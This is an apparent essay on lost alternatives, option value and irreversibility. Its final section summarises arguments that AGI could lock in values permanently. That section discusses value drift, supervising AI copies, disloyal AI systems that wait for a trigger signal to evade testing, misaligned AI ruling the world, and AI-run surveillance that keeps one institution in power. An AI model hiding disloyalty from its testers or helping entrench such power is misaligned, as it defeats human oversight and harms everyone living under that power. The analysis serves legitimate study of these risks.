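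The readability score of zero fairly described what people could do in the 1980s but poorly predicted what they could do later. Something can look destroyed when its information survives and only the means of reading it is missing. The scrolls that earlier scholars left alone are now the most promising, although nobody in 1753 could have known how long it would be worth waiting. Better scanners won't help with the codices that Landa burned, because their ashes no longer hold the pages in order.

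### Roman concrete

Builders in western Europe mostly stopped using Roman concrete after the empire fell, but they could still read about it, so popular accounts that often treat it as a lost secret are only partly right. In the first century BC the architect Vitruvius wrote down a recipe of one part lime to three parts volcanic sand, or one to two for work under water. His book survived, and so did buildings such as the Pantheon in Rome, whose concrete dome is about 1,900 years old.

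Vitruvius described treating quicklime with water before mixing it with the sand. Linda Seymour, Admir Masic and colleagues argued in 2023 that Roman builders often added the quicklime directly, which made the mixture very hot and left small lumps of lime in it. If the concrete later cracks and water gets in, the lumps dissolve and the calcium forms new crystals that fill the crack. The researchers made concrete with and without quicklime, cracked it and ran water through the cracks. The quicklime samples sealed themselves within two weeks, and the others did not. The surviving Roman concrete thus gave researchers important information that was missing from Vitruvius's recipe.

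Even so, modern engineers have little reason to go back to Roman methods for most purposes. Concrete made with Portland cement, which Joseph Aspdin patented in 1824, hardens faster, and steel reinforcement lets builders make structures the Romans could not. The surviving Roman buildings are also an unrepresentative sample, because the poorly made ones collapsed.

### The missing years

A perfect reconstruction restores an alternative as it was when it disappeared, without the improvements its users would have made since. For a technology, this may only mean a delay. Suppose a method would have improved by 1% a year, but people forget it for 200 years. If they had kept it, it would be about 7.3 times as good by the end of that time. If modern engineers then recover the original version and improve it by 5% a year, they will need about 51 years to overtake the version that would have existed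 without the loss. People in the meantime still went without it, as drivers did during the long absence of good electric cars.

This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as better. Engineers can measure the strength of concrete, but a moral tradition changes partly by revising its own standards. Confucians spent two thousand years answering critics, and in the twelfth century Zhu Xi reworked their doctrines partly in response to Buddhism. Mohism died out before Buddhism had any following in China. A philosopher today could write a Mohist reply to Buddhism, but she would have grown up with the traditions that survived, and other Mohists would not have spent centuries arguing with her answer. Her version might be better than the one history would have produced, but it would be different, and nobody could say by how much.

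### Ideas that never got a fair trial

Comparisons are harder still when an alternative was never developed. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker named one way this happens. A research idea wins this lottery if it suits existing computers and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out many of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the many simultaneous calculations they required. Graphics chips, which came from the video games industry, later made neural networks practical. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers trained similar networks with a small number of graphics chips.

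Neural networks were a displaced alternative for about two decades before they became the dominant approach. People know that hardware had held the networks back only because suitable chips appeared for unrelated reasons. If an idea needs a kind of computer that nobody has built, researchers may be unable to tell it from a bad idea.

The philosopher Hasok Chang tries to recover neglected scientific knowledge, an activity he calls complementary science. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and later work, he returned to old reports that pure water does not always boil at 100°C at normal pressure. The eighteenth-century scientist Jean-André De Luc had spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached about 112°C before it boiled. Chang repeated several of the early experiments and confirmed that the boiling point varies with the container and the amount of dissolved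 air. Some specialists knew this, but it had largely disappeared from basic science teaching.

Chang has a weaker case for phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) he argued that chemists abandoned it too early, and that keeping it alongside the theory of oxygen might have led them sooner to ideas about chemical energy and electrons. Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman reply that the phlogiston theories had accumulated serious problems by 1791. Chang can't test his claim by repeating experiments, as he did with boiling water, because it concerns how nineteenth-century chemistry might have developed.

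*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes a similar argument about science as a whole. Mabrok compares scientists to an algorithm that always moves downhill, and so stops in the nearest valley even if there is a deeper one elsewhere. In this comparison, height represents a scientific framework's combined shortcomings: what it fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with and how much it obscures. He claims that no small change to the current framework would reduce these shortcomings much, but that a very different framework would have smaller ones overall.

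Mabrok's best example is the work of Haithem Taha, an engineer who published a new theory of how wings produce lift in 2022. The standard theory assumes a wing with one sharp trailing edge, and it fails for wings with several sharp edges or none. Taha started from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used but didn't. According to Mabrok, the standard theory is a special case of Taha's. Mabrok also discusses geometric algebra, which William Clifford developed in 1878. It reduces the four usual equations of electromagnetism to one, but a rival notation that was easier to teach displaced it.

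Mabrok considers the objection that science has already escaped many dead ends, for example through relativity and quantum mechanics. He replies that even these revolutions kept most of the older mathematics. The reply is reasonable, but he offers no way to measure *C*(*f*), so the existence of a much better framework remains a conjecture. His examples are also displaced alternatives that somebody had written down. Mabrok suggests that AI systems could search old literature for forgotten methods that fit current problems, but this would help only with recorded ideas.

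### Running history again

Measuring the worth of an unexplored alternative would require a second history in which people had explored it. Biologists can come close with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them a small amount of glucose every day. The liquid they grew in also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about fifteen years and 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate.

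Lenski's team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart that population from different points in its past. If the new ability needed only one very rare mutation, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce it. Fewer than twenty of the thousands of fresh cultures evolved the ability, and all of those came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Blount and colleagues concluded in 2008 that an earlier mutation had made the later one possible, so the outcome depended on the population's history.

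In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich found that *E. coli* could evolve the ability much faster when given long periods with citrate as the main or only food, instead of fresh glucose every day. They obtained 46 separate strains that ate citrate, some within 12 generations. They argued that the long delay in Lenski's experiment came from its conditions and didn't show that the trait depended on a rare history. Lenski and Blount replied that their conclusion had always been about evolution under those conditions.

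Both results can be right. History mattered a great deal when citrate was a useful extra, and much less when the bacteria had little else to eat. If human inventions work similarly, people are likely to rediscover an option that meets an urgent need, while rediscovering one that would merely have been good for them could depend on a long series of accidents. The comparison is loose, since people can look ahead and copy each other. They also can't restart a society from an earlier point, as they can a frozen culture or a stored copy of a retired AI model.

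### Would somebody else have found it?

The best reason to be optimistic about missed ideas is that different people often have the same one. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Overlooked ideas may also return. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866 to little notice, and in 1900 three botanists reported similar results within a few months of each other.

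These cases are less independent than they look, because the discoverers often read the same books and worked on the same problems. A more basic limitation is that the list can't include ideas nobody has had.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described a way to estimate the number of missing ideas. In his model, 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, which represent possible discoveries. The chance that exactly *k* men reach for a particular apple is approximately 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. On average, 184 apples are chosen by two men, 61 by three and 15 by four. The sociologist Robert Merton had counted similar numbers of real discoveries, with 179 made independently by two people, 51 by three and 17 by four. By the same formula, an average of 368 apples, or 37%, are chosen by nobody.

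The estimate that about a third of possible discoveries go unmade covers only ideas that were about as easy to find as the ones people found, because the calculation assumes that all the apples are equally easy to reach. Suppose there are another 10,000 at the top of the tree and nobody touches any of them. The numbers of apples with two, three or four men would stay the same, so we can't tell from the data whether there are many harder ideas or none.

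Moral ideas sometimes recur too. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, who almost certainly knew nothing of Mozi, published a theory that judged actions by their consequences for everyone affected. He measured those consequences by happiness rather than by wealth, population and order, as Mozi had, but the resemblance is close enough to suggest that Mohism's central idea was not lost for good when Mohism disappeared. The idea still took about 2,200 years to recur, and a whole way of life is much less likely to return because many more parts would have to come together again.

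### Which losses are final

The most clearly permanent losses are physical. If fire, decay or death has removed every trace of a text or a language, money can't bring it back. This is almost certainly true of most of what Landa burned and of languages that died before anyone recorded them. Outsiders can't always tell when a loss has reached this point, as the Herculaneum scrolls show, so it makes sense to be cautious about declaring something unrecoverable and even more cautious about throwing it away.

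Many other losses can be reversed with enough money and effort. Anyone can study Mozi or make Roman-style concrete, and a country could in principle rebuild its railways to a different gauge. Reviving a language is harder, because parents have to speak it to their children for decades. Delay can also make recovery impossible. A few linguists can record a language while ten elderly people still speak it, but after those speakers die, even a much larger project may fail to recover it. Values are especially vulnerable to delay, because much of what people know about living by them is never written down, and children who grow up with different values may see no reason to revive the old ones.

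It isn't clear what recovery would mean for an alternative that was never explored. Somebody may still discover it, but they would have no reason to think an earlier generation had lost it, and if nobody does, nobody will miss it. Such losses could be the largest of all or unimportant, and neither the people who worry about early choices nor the sceptics can use them as evidence.

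## How much is it worth to keep an alternative open?

Nobody can know in advance what an undeveloped alternative would be worth, but people still have to decide how much to give up to keep it available. Economists first studied this problem for wild places. Krutilla (1967) drew attention to large and often irreversible changes in the American landscape. In "Conservation Reconsidered", his better-known article of the same year, he argued that technology can find substitutes for most raw materials but not for unspoiled nature. If a dam floods a canyon, engineers can later find another source of electricity, but they can't replace the canyon. *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50*, published by Resources, lists the option of enjoying such places later as one of his reasons for valuing them.

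Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an authority choosing whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. If the authority waits, it can still allow clearing next year, but it can't bring the forest back once it is cleared. They concluded that if the authority expects to know more by then about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain payoff with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

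Arrow and Fisher's extra value is called quasi-option value, because "option value" already meant the premium that cautious people would pay to be sure of access later. Quasi-option value comes from learning and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

### A two-period example

Suppose a planner can commit now to design X, which pays 10 in each of two periods. The planner could instead wait, which pays only 6 in the first period, and then choose between X and a rival design, Y. Y has a 30% chance of paying 30 in the second period and otherwise pays nothing, and the planner will know which before choosing. Committing to X now rules out Y for good.

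| | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to X | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then choose the better design | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Wait, as valued by a planner who ignores learning | 6 | 10 | 16 |

After waiting, the planner takes 30 from Y if it is good and 10 from X if it isn't, so the second period is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. In total, waiting is worth 22 and committing is worth 20. A planner who forgets that news is coming would compare X's 10 with Y's average of 9, expect to choose X in the second period, value waiting at 16, and therefore commit. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations of waiting, 22 − 16 = 6.

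Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from the net gain from being able to wait, a measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in the study of business investment. The net gain here is only 2, because the planner gives up 4 in the first period to gain 6 in the second. If waiting yielded 3 in the first period instead of 6, the quasi-option value would still be 6, but waiting would total 19 and committing would be better. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. In the original example, the planner should pay no more than 2 to keep Y available.

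Keeping an alternative open is worth more when its payoff is more uncertain. If Y were certain to pay 9, no new information could change the choice, and the quasi-option value would be zero. If Y had a 10% chance of paying 90, its average would still be 9, but waiting would be worth 6 + 9 + 9 = 24 and the quasi-option value would rise to 8. An alternative may therefore deserve protection even if most people expect it to be worse than the established design, because the planner can drop it if it fails.

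### Where the information comes from

Delaying a decision gains nothing if no new information will arrive, as OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis notes. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This assumption fits a forest, which ecologists can study while it stands, better than it fits an untried technology.

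If the planner can find out what Y is worth only by trying it, then waiting idly is worth 16 and committing to X is better. A trial that revealed Y's value would make waiting the better choice again, provided that running the trial reduced the total value by less than 2. Small trials work well for reactors and keyboards, but less well for values. A few families can live by an unusual rule about property or raising children, but they can't discover how a whole country would work under it.

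### Delay is irreversible too

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every choice is irreversible in some respect, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. A country that delays an oil project by five years loses the use of the oil during those years. In the two-period example, the planner never recovers the 4 points given up by waiting. Irreversibility alone isn't much of a reason for caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and hardly matters.

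Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two concerns. Some want to pay for flexibility while they learn more, as Arrow and Fisher recommended. Others think the thing at risk is unique, so neither money nor another good of equal value would replace it. He adds that a unique thing is not infinitely valuable, since people make trade-offs even about their friendships and their children's safety. The second concern seems important for lost ways of life, because a single score for a Mohist community, however high, would leave out that nothing else is quite like it.

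In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the judge Richard Posner defended early emissions cuts as the purchase of an option to slow warming more cheaply later. But nobody can recover the money spent on equipment that cuts emissions, and replacing coal with nuclear power brings other long-lasting risks. As Sunstein puts it, people are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He concludes that the permanent losses from climate change probably justify the investment, but he bases this on comparing the sizes and probabilities of the losses.

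He also discusses an American law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. In a 1989 case, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that a court deciding whether to halt a project should consider the risk of letting an agency proceed without this study. Officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it, so a late study may change nothing. An option can remain legally open but be worth very little because the people who hold it no longer consider it.

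Waiting is also dangerous if somebody else can make the choice in the meantime. Suppose a rival imposes its own design with probability *q* while the planner waits, leaving the planner nothing in the second period. Waiting is then worth 6 + 16(1 − *q*), compared with 20 for committing, so committing is better once *q* passes 12.5%, a fairly small risk.

However, this assumes that committing gives complete protection. If the rival is just as likely to displace X after the planner has adopted it, committing is worth only 10 + 10(1 − *q*), and waiting remains better until *q* reaches one third. Two planners who would both prefer to wait may also rush to commit, since each one's preparations raise the other's estimate of *q*. An agreement to wait could then leave both better off, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

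### When learning favours acting now

The prospect of learning doesn't always favour the more cautious choice, even without a rival. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing decisions, or for benefits that rise in a straight line. Many decisions are about how much to do, and benefits often level off. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that in such cases the prospect of better information can justify a larger irreversible commitment today.

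In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers once it knows. A simplified version shows why learning the price before hiring can encourage the firm to buy. Suppose a machine costs 5, has no resale value and needs one worker, who costs 4. Its output will sell for either 16 or nothing, with equal probability. If the firm had to hire the worker before learning the price, it would spend 9 to earn 8 on average, so it shouldn't buy the machine. If it learns the price first, it hires only when the price is 16, which leaves 12 after wages. That happens half the time, so the machine brings in 6 on average and is worth buying for 5.

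The firm can't reverse the purchase, but having the machine lets it act on good news. If workers could easily do the job without the machine, the firm would have less reason to buy early. Some social commitments work the same way. A country that builds universities can't recover the cost, but it will be better able to act on what it later learns.

Climate economists found further exceptions. In models that Charles Kolstad published in 1996, spending on pollution control was as hard to undo as the pollution, and the prospect of learning more could justify spending less at first. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that global warming does not meet Epstein's conditions for caution, and that expecting to learn more can justify higher emissions today. People who will soon know how harmful warming is can respond to bad news with deep cuts, so they need less protection beforehand. The case for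 early caution returns if the news might be so bad that cuts would not be enough, and people would want to remove gas already in the air but couldn't.

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated these exceptions. They argue that several conditions thought necessary for the irreversibility effect are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They also define caution as staying close to whichever first choice leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest investment. In a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher still found that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

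The original all-or-nothing result is probably the most relevant to a choice that would destroy an alternative completely. It shows that the prospect of learning always counts in favour of waiting, but not that the gain will outweigh the disadvantages of waiting.

### Uncertainty about values

The authority in charge of the redwoods is waiting for facts. When the choice concerns values, people may also be unsure which moral view is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Permanently locking in the accepted morality of Europe in 1700 would have locked in slavery too. Leaving moral questions open was worth a great deal because people later found better answers.

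The economics paper *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives the value of preserving an asset from uncertainty about what people will want in future. It finds that, under certain conditions, allowing for this uncertainty is equivalent to discounting future benefits less heavily. But a change in what people want isn't necessarily an improvement. If later generations come to like wilderness more, that is a good reason to leave them some, but the same reasoning doesn't justify leaving them the means to be cruel if they come to like cruelty more.

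Treating moral change as learning requires a standard by which later views can be better than earlier ones. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that this doesn't require objective moral facts. A person who doubts that such facts exist can still ask what they would value after an ideal process of reflection, and worry that society will settle on something else. This gives the planner something to learn about, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn it.

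### A narrow target

How much people lose by closing off alternatives also depends on how much better the best futures are than ordinary good ones. In one of the *Better Futures* essays, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of one that goes exceptionally well, and argue that few likely futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed for what is best. A rich, free and peaceful society could fall far short because of one mistake, such as being wrong about the rights of digital minds or about whether a good life needs more than pleasant experiences.

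In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only 1/32, or about 3%, of the maximum, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4%. If an early choice locks in a bad value that fixes one factor at 0.1, the future can never be worth more than a tenth of the maximum, even if people remain free to improve the other four factors.

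The model depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. In practice, a society that thinks carefully about one moral question may be more likely to get the others right. The chance that a future scores above 0.5 is less than one in a thousand if the five factors are independent, and about 13% if they always move together. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

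Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is unintuitive. It implies that many futures that seem wonderful are less valuable than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction, though they add that taking the gamble could still be wrong. One objection is that little is missing from a future in which everyone is happy and free. They examine moral views that would support this objection and find that most are demanding in some way. Some require nearly all the resources within reach to go to their best use, while others imply that even a tiny amount of suffering makes a future much less valuable than the best one. The remaining, easygoing views subtract the bad from the good and then cap the total at a fairly low level. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these views implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could then move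 an enormous future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

In the two-period example, a narrow target could mean that Y is worth 300 instead of 30, with the same 30% chance. Waiting would then be worth 6 + 90 + 7 = 103, and committing to X would still be worth 20. The quasi-option value would be only 7, because even a planner who ignored learning would wait for a design worth 90 on average. Shutting out Y would lose 83, but only 7 of that would come from failing to learn. Quasi-option value is therefore a poor measure of what is at stake when an alternative disappears.

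If only a narrow range of futures would be very good, the case for any particular lost alternative is also weaker, because most alternatives would fall outside that range too. People then have more reason to preserve their ability to search for better options than to regret each one they lost. MacAskill similarly warns against committing today to one vision of the ideal future, because people know so little about what the best futures would be like.

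All these calculations, including the one that values Y at 30 and X at 10, assume some way of putting different moral views on one scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a planner who divides her confidence equally among three versions of utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by wellbeing. A comfortable utopia in our solar system scores 0.8 out of 1 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, on which the value of a larger civilisation has no limit. The average is about 0.53, but it treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on all three views. Other reasonable ways of setting the scale give the third view more weight, and can reverse the choice between a safe plan and one that risks disaster for a chance at the best future.

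### Weitzman's libraries

When money is limited, people also have to choose which alternatives to protect. In the 1990s, the economist Martin Weitzman developed a method for making this choice among endangered species. In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), he compared each species to a library and its genes to books. The diversity of a collection of libraries is the number of different books it holds, so a library full of books that the others already have adds little.

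Suppose there are three libraries with ten books each. The first two share nine books, and the third shares none with either. Together they hold 21 different books. If the first library burns down, the collection loses one book, but if the third burns down, it loses ten. The loss also depends on whether the other libraries survive. If the second has a 50% chance of surviving, keeping the first saves an expected 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 books.

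To rank conservation projects, Weitzman added a species' distinctiveness to its direct value to people, multiplied the sum by how much the project would improve its chance of survival, and divided by the cost. The same approach would favour an isolated language or moral tradition over one with many close relatives. Utilitarianism, for example, is now a partial substitute for Mohism's central idea, but Mohism's disciplined organisation has no obvious substitute.

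The method is harder to use for values than for species. Biologists can measure genetic differences, but there is no agreed way to measure how much two moral codes differ. A distinctive code can also be a bad one. A code that glorified torture would be unusual but not worth living by, and historians might reasonably preserve a full record of it without wanting anybody to revive it. The method also can't rank unexplored alternatives, since nobody knows what they contain.

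In Weitzman's approach, people can value variety for its own sake as well as for what they may learn from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future of almost identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If variety matters in itself, such a future could lose nearly all its potential value even though nobody living in it had any complaint.

### Who will choose later?

The planner has so far assumed that whoever chooses in the second period will choose well. Suppose instead that they recognise a good Y with probability *r* and otherwise settle for X. Waiting is then worth 16 + 6*r*, so it beats committing only if *r* is above two thirds. Committing is also better if they recognise every good Y but adopt Y more than two times in seven when it is worthless.

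If their values have drifted so that they choose between X and Y without regard to what either is worth, their choice is like a coin toss. Waiting is then worth 15.5, slightly less than even the planner who ignored learning expected. In this essay's terms, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the general point that delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will do more good later.

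Keeping an option open also leaves it open to people who would misuse it. Suppose that, if the planner waits, a rival may take power and impose a design worth −20 in the second period. Waiting is then worse than committing once the probability of a takeover passes about 5.6%, compared with 12.5% when a takeover made the second period worth nothing. But committing helps only if it would stop the rival. A tyrant willing to ignore the law can also ignore an earlier commitment, while more scrupulous successors would obey it even if they had found something better.

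Sunstein recognises that people sometimes want less flexibility, and may even pay to give it up. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A society might likewise bind itself if it expects to be short-sighted or to give in to powerful interests. Sunstein calls the benefit "precommitment value" and warns that such commitments can create problems of their own. He also notes that the burden of preserving some people's flexibility may fall on those least able to bear it. A member of Parliament who wanted more evidence before banning the slave trade in 1807 would have been asking enslaved people to endure the harm caused by the delay.

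The objection about unwise successors is strongest when there is a specific reason to distrust them, such as a government that is already dismantling its courts. It is much weaker when the only evidence is that later people may disagree with the planner, because the planner may be wrong. The Corwin Amendment would have restricted later generations to protect slavery, and the Americans who abolished slavery four years later chose more wisely.

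## Could advanced AI make a set of values permanent?

Like every earlier attempt to fix a society's values, the Corwin Amendment would have relied on people to enforce it. AI systems might be more reliable enforcers. In their essay for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue almost any values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

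"AGI and Lock-In" makes three claims. First, people with AGI could store detailed values without losing any information. Second, they could build an institution out of AI systems that would carry out those values competently and faithfully. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years. These claims are about what would be feasible with enough money and effort, not whether anyone will do it.

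### Storing values

Founders usually leave written instructions, but questions eventually come up that the founders didn't foresee. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, for example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead of a text. This might be an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders, or a digital emulation of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible. Later officials could start it up and ask for a ruling.

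Digital error correction can protect such a mind from decay. Suppose three computers each hold a copy of one binary digit, and each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong during a year. At the end of each year the computers compare copies, accept the majority, and correct any copy that disagrees. They get the wrong answer only if at least two copies have failed that year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

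Three copies wouldn't be enough for a thousand years, since the small yearly risks add up to a 26% chance of at least one wrong majority. With eleven copies, the chance is about 0.04% over a million years. Each extra copy costs the same as the last, while the error rate falls exponentially as copies are added. A stored mind would contain an enormous number of digits, which creates many more chances for error. But engineers have more efficient codes than simple copying, and ordinary hardware is already far more reliable than the hardware in this example.

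Voting works only if the copies fail independently. An earthquake can destroy every computer in a building, so the institution would need to keep copies in many places. If some event had a 0.1% chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the institution would have a 63% chance of losing the original within a thousand years, however many copies it kept.

### Why stored values may still drift

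Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but the program may still reach conclusions that its makers would have rejected. An AI system that governs a changing world has to keep learning. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that new experience can alter. If AI systems are similar, learning could cause value drift, a gradual and unintended change in what they aim for. Even a system that stores its goal word for word may come to interpret the words differently. For example, a system instructed to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a million copies of the same digital person should get a million votes.

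Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could restart the original judge, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the choice of facts might sway the judge, several copies could receive different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and compare answers. The institution could often reset its workers to a well-tested state. If a job required years of experience, less experienced copies could supervise the worker and block anything dangerous. Supervisors could also test each system in simulated emergencies and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

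These checks would probably catch random drift, but they are weaker against a mistake that every copy shares. If the original judge's reasoning is flawed, a thousand fresh copies may all accept the same bad argument and vote the same way. Tests could also miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal the testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues recommend close supervision whenever such a signal appears, which assumes that the supervisors are trustworthy.

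If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could refuse to consider it. An extreme version would halt all philosophy, and a still more extreme one would also halt technology, so that the stored values never had to be applied to anything new. These measures might prevent the values from drifting, but they would also prevent the society from correcting any moral mistakes its founders had made.

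All of this assumes that the founders can solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI system the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody has solved it, but think that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version. The systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors. Their values would only need to be close enough to satisfy the founders, whose alternative might be to trust many generations of human successors.

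If nobody solves even this easier version of the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. That rule could also last a very long time, though with values that no human had chosen.

### Keeping power

Past regimes have fallen to invasion, rebellion, disputed successions and new technology. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with no military or economic rival, whose soldiers and officials are all loyal AI systems. It would have no foreign enemies on Earth and no generals who might stage a coup.

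Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Toby Ord has estimated the natural risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would last about a million years on average. Machines should last longer, because the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and computers could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

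The institution could watch every person with a separate AI system. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the same surveillance would cost about $88 a year per person after thirty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space.

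They consider the claims about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would carry out the stored values faithfully. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by stopping all change. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and therefore new technology. If they set aside the danger of meeting aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

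This ordering makes sense, but the defence claim assumes that an institution already has uncontested power. Such an institution could probably keep its power, but gaining it, or getting most of the world's governments to hand it over, may be much harder.

### Other routes to permanence

MacAskill adds several ways for values to last, including immortality, and some of them don't need a world government. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Living longer might help a dictator less than copying himself. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first, and a loyal army of copies would help guard against those.

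Rulers could also design their successors. Most future minds may be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator who designed subjects to sincerely love the regime would hardly need to watch them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if each company or family built the accepted morality of its time into the minds it created. MacAskill compares this with Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, successors designed to keep their makers' values could stop it.

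People might even make their own values permanent. A religious believer could edit her mind so that no evidence could shake her faith. Others might feel pressure to do something similar to prove their loyalty to a party or a moral cause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that advanced AI could let countries make promises they can't revoke, including a promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if retaliating would hurt them too.

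MacAskill also considers defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If this remained true of star systems, whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. He thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies, so a race to claim star systems might begin soon after AGI. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest.

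Defence-dominance fixes who controls what, but the owners could still change their minds. It locks in values only if something else, such as immortality or self-modification, keeps the owners' values from changing.

### The mathematics of lasting

A simple formula shows how hard it is to make a change permanent. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney considers an action that makes a lasting difference, such as getting a country to adopt a better constitution. The action's effect can end when something destroys the constitution, or when the country would have adopted it anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the effect lasts at least *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

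| Disrupting events per year (*r*) | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Judging by their lifespans, national constitutions have about a 4% chance of ending each year. Even if that chance were 1%, only about one in 22,000 would last a thousand years. To have a reasonable chance of lasting a million years, a set of values would need to be tens of thousands of times less likely than a typical constitution to end in any given year.

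Tarsney tests how much the rate *r* matters by comparing $1 million for public health with $1 million for preventing human extinction, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the second. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, spending on preventing extinction does more expected good only when *r* is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity never leaves the solar system, *r* has to be below about one in 80 million a year. He thinks *r* is probably below 1% a year in this example, but can't say how far below. Values might well be less durable than civilisation, since a civilisation can change its values many times without dying out.

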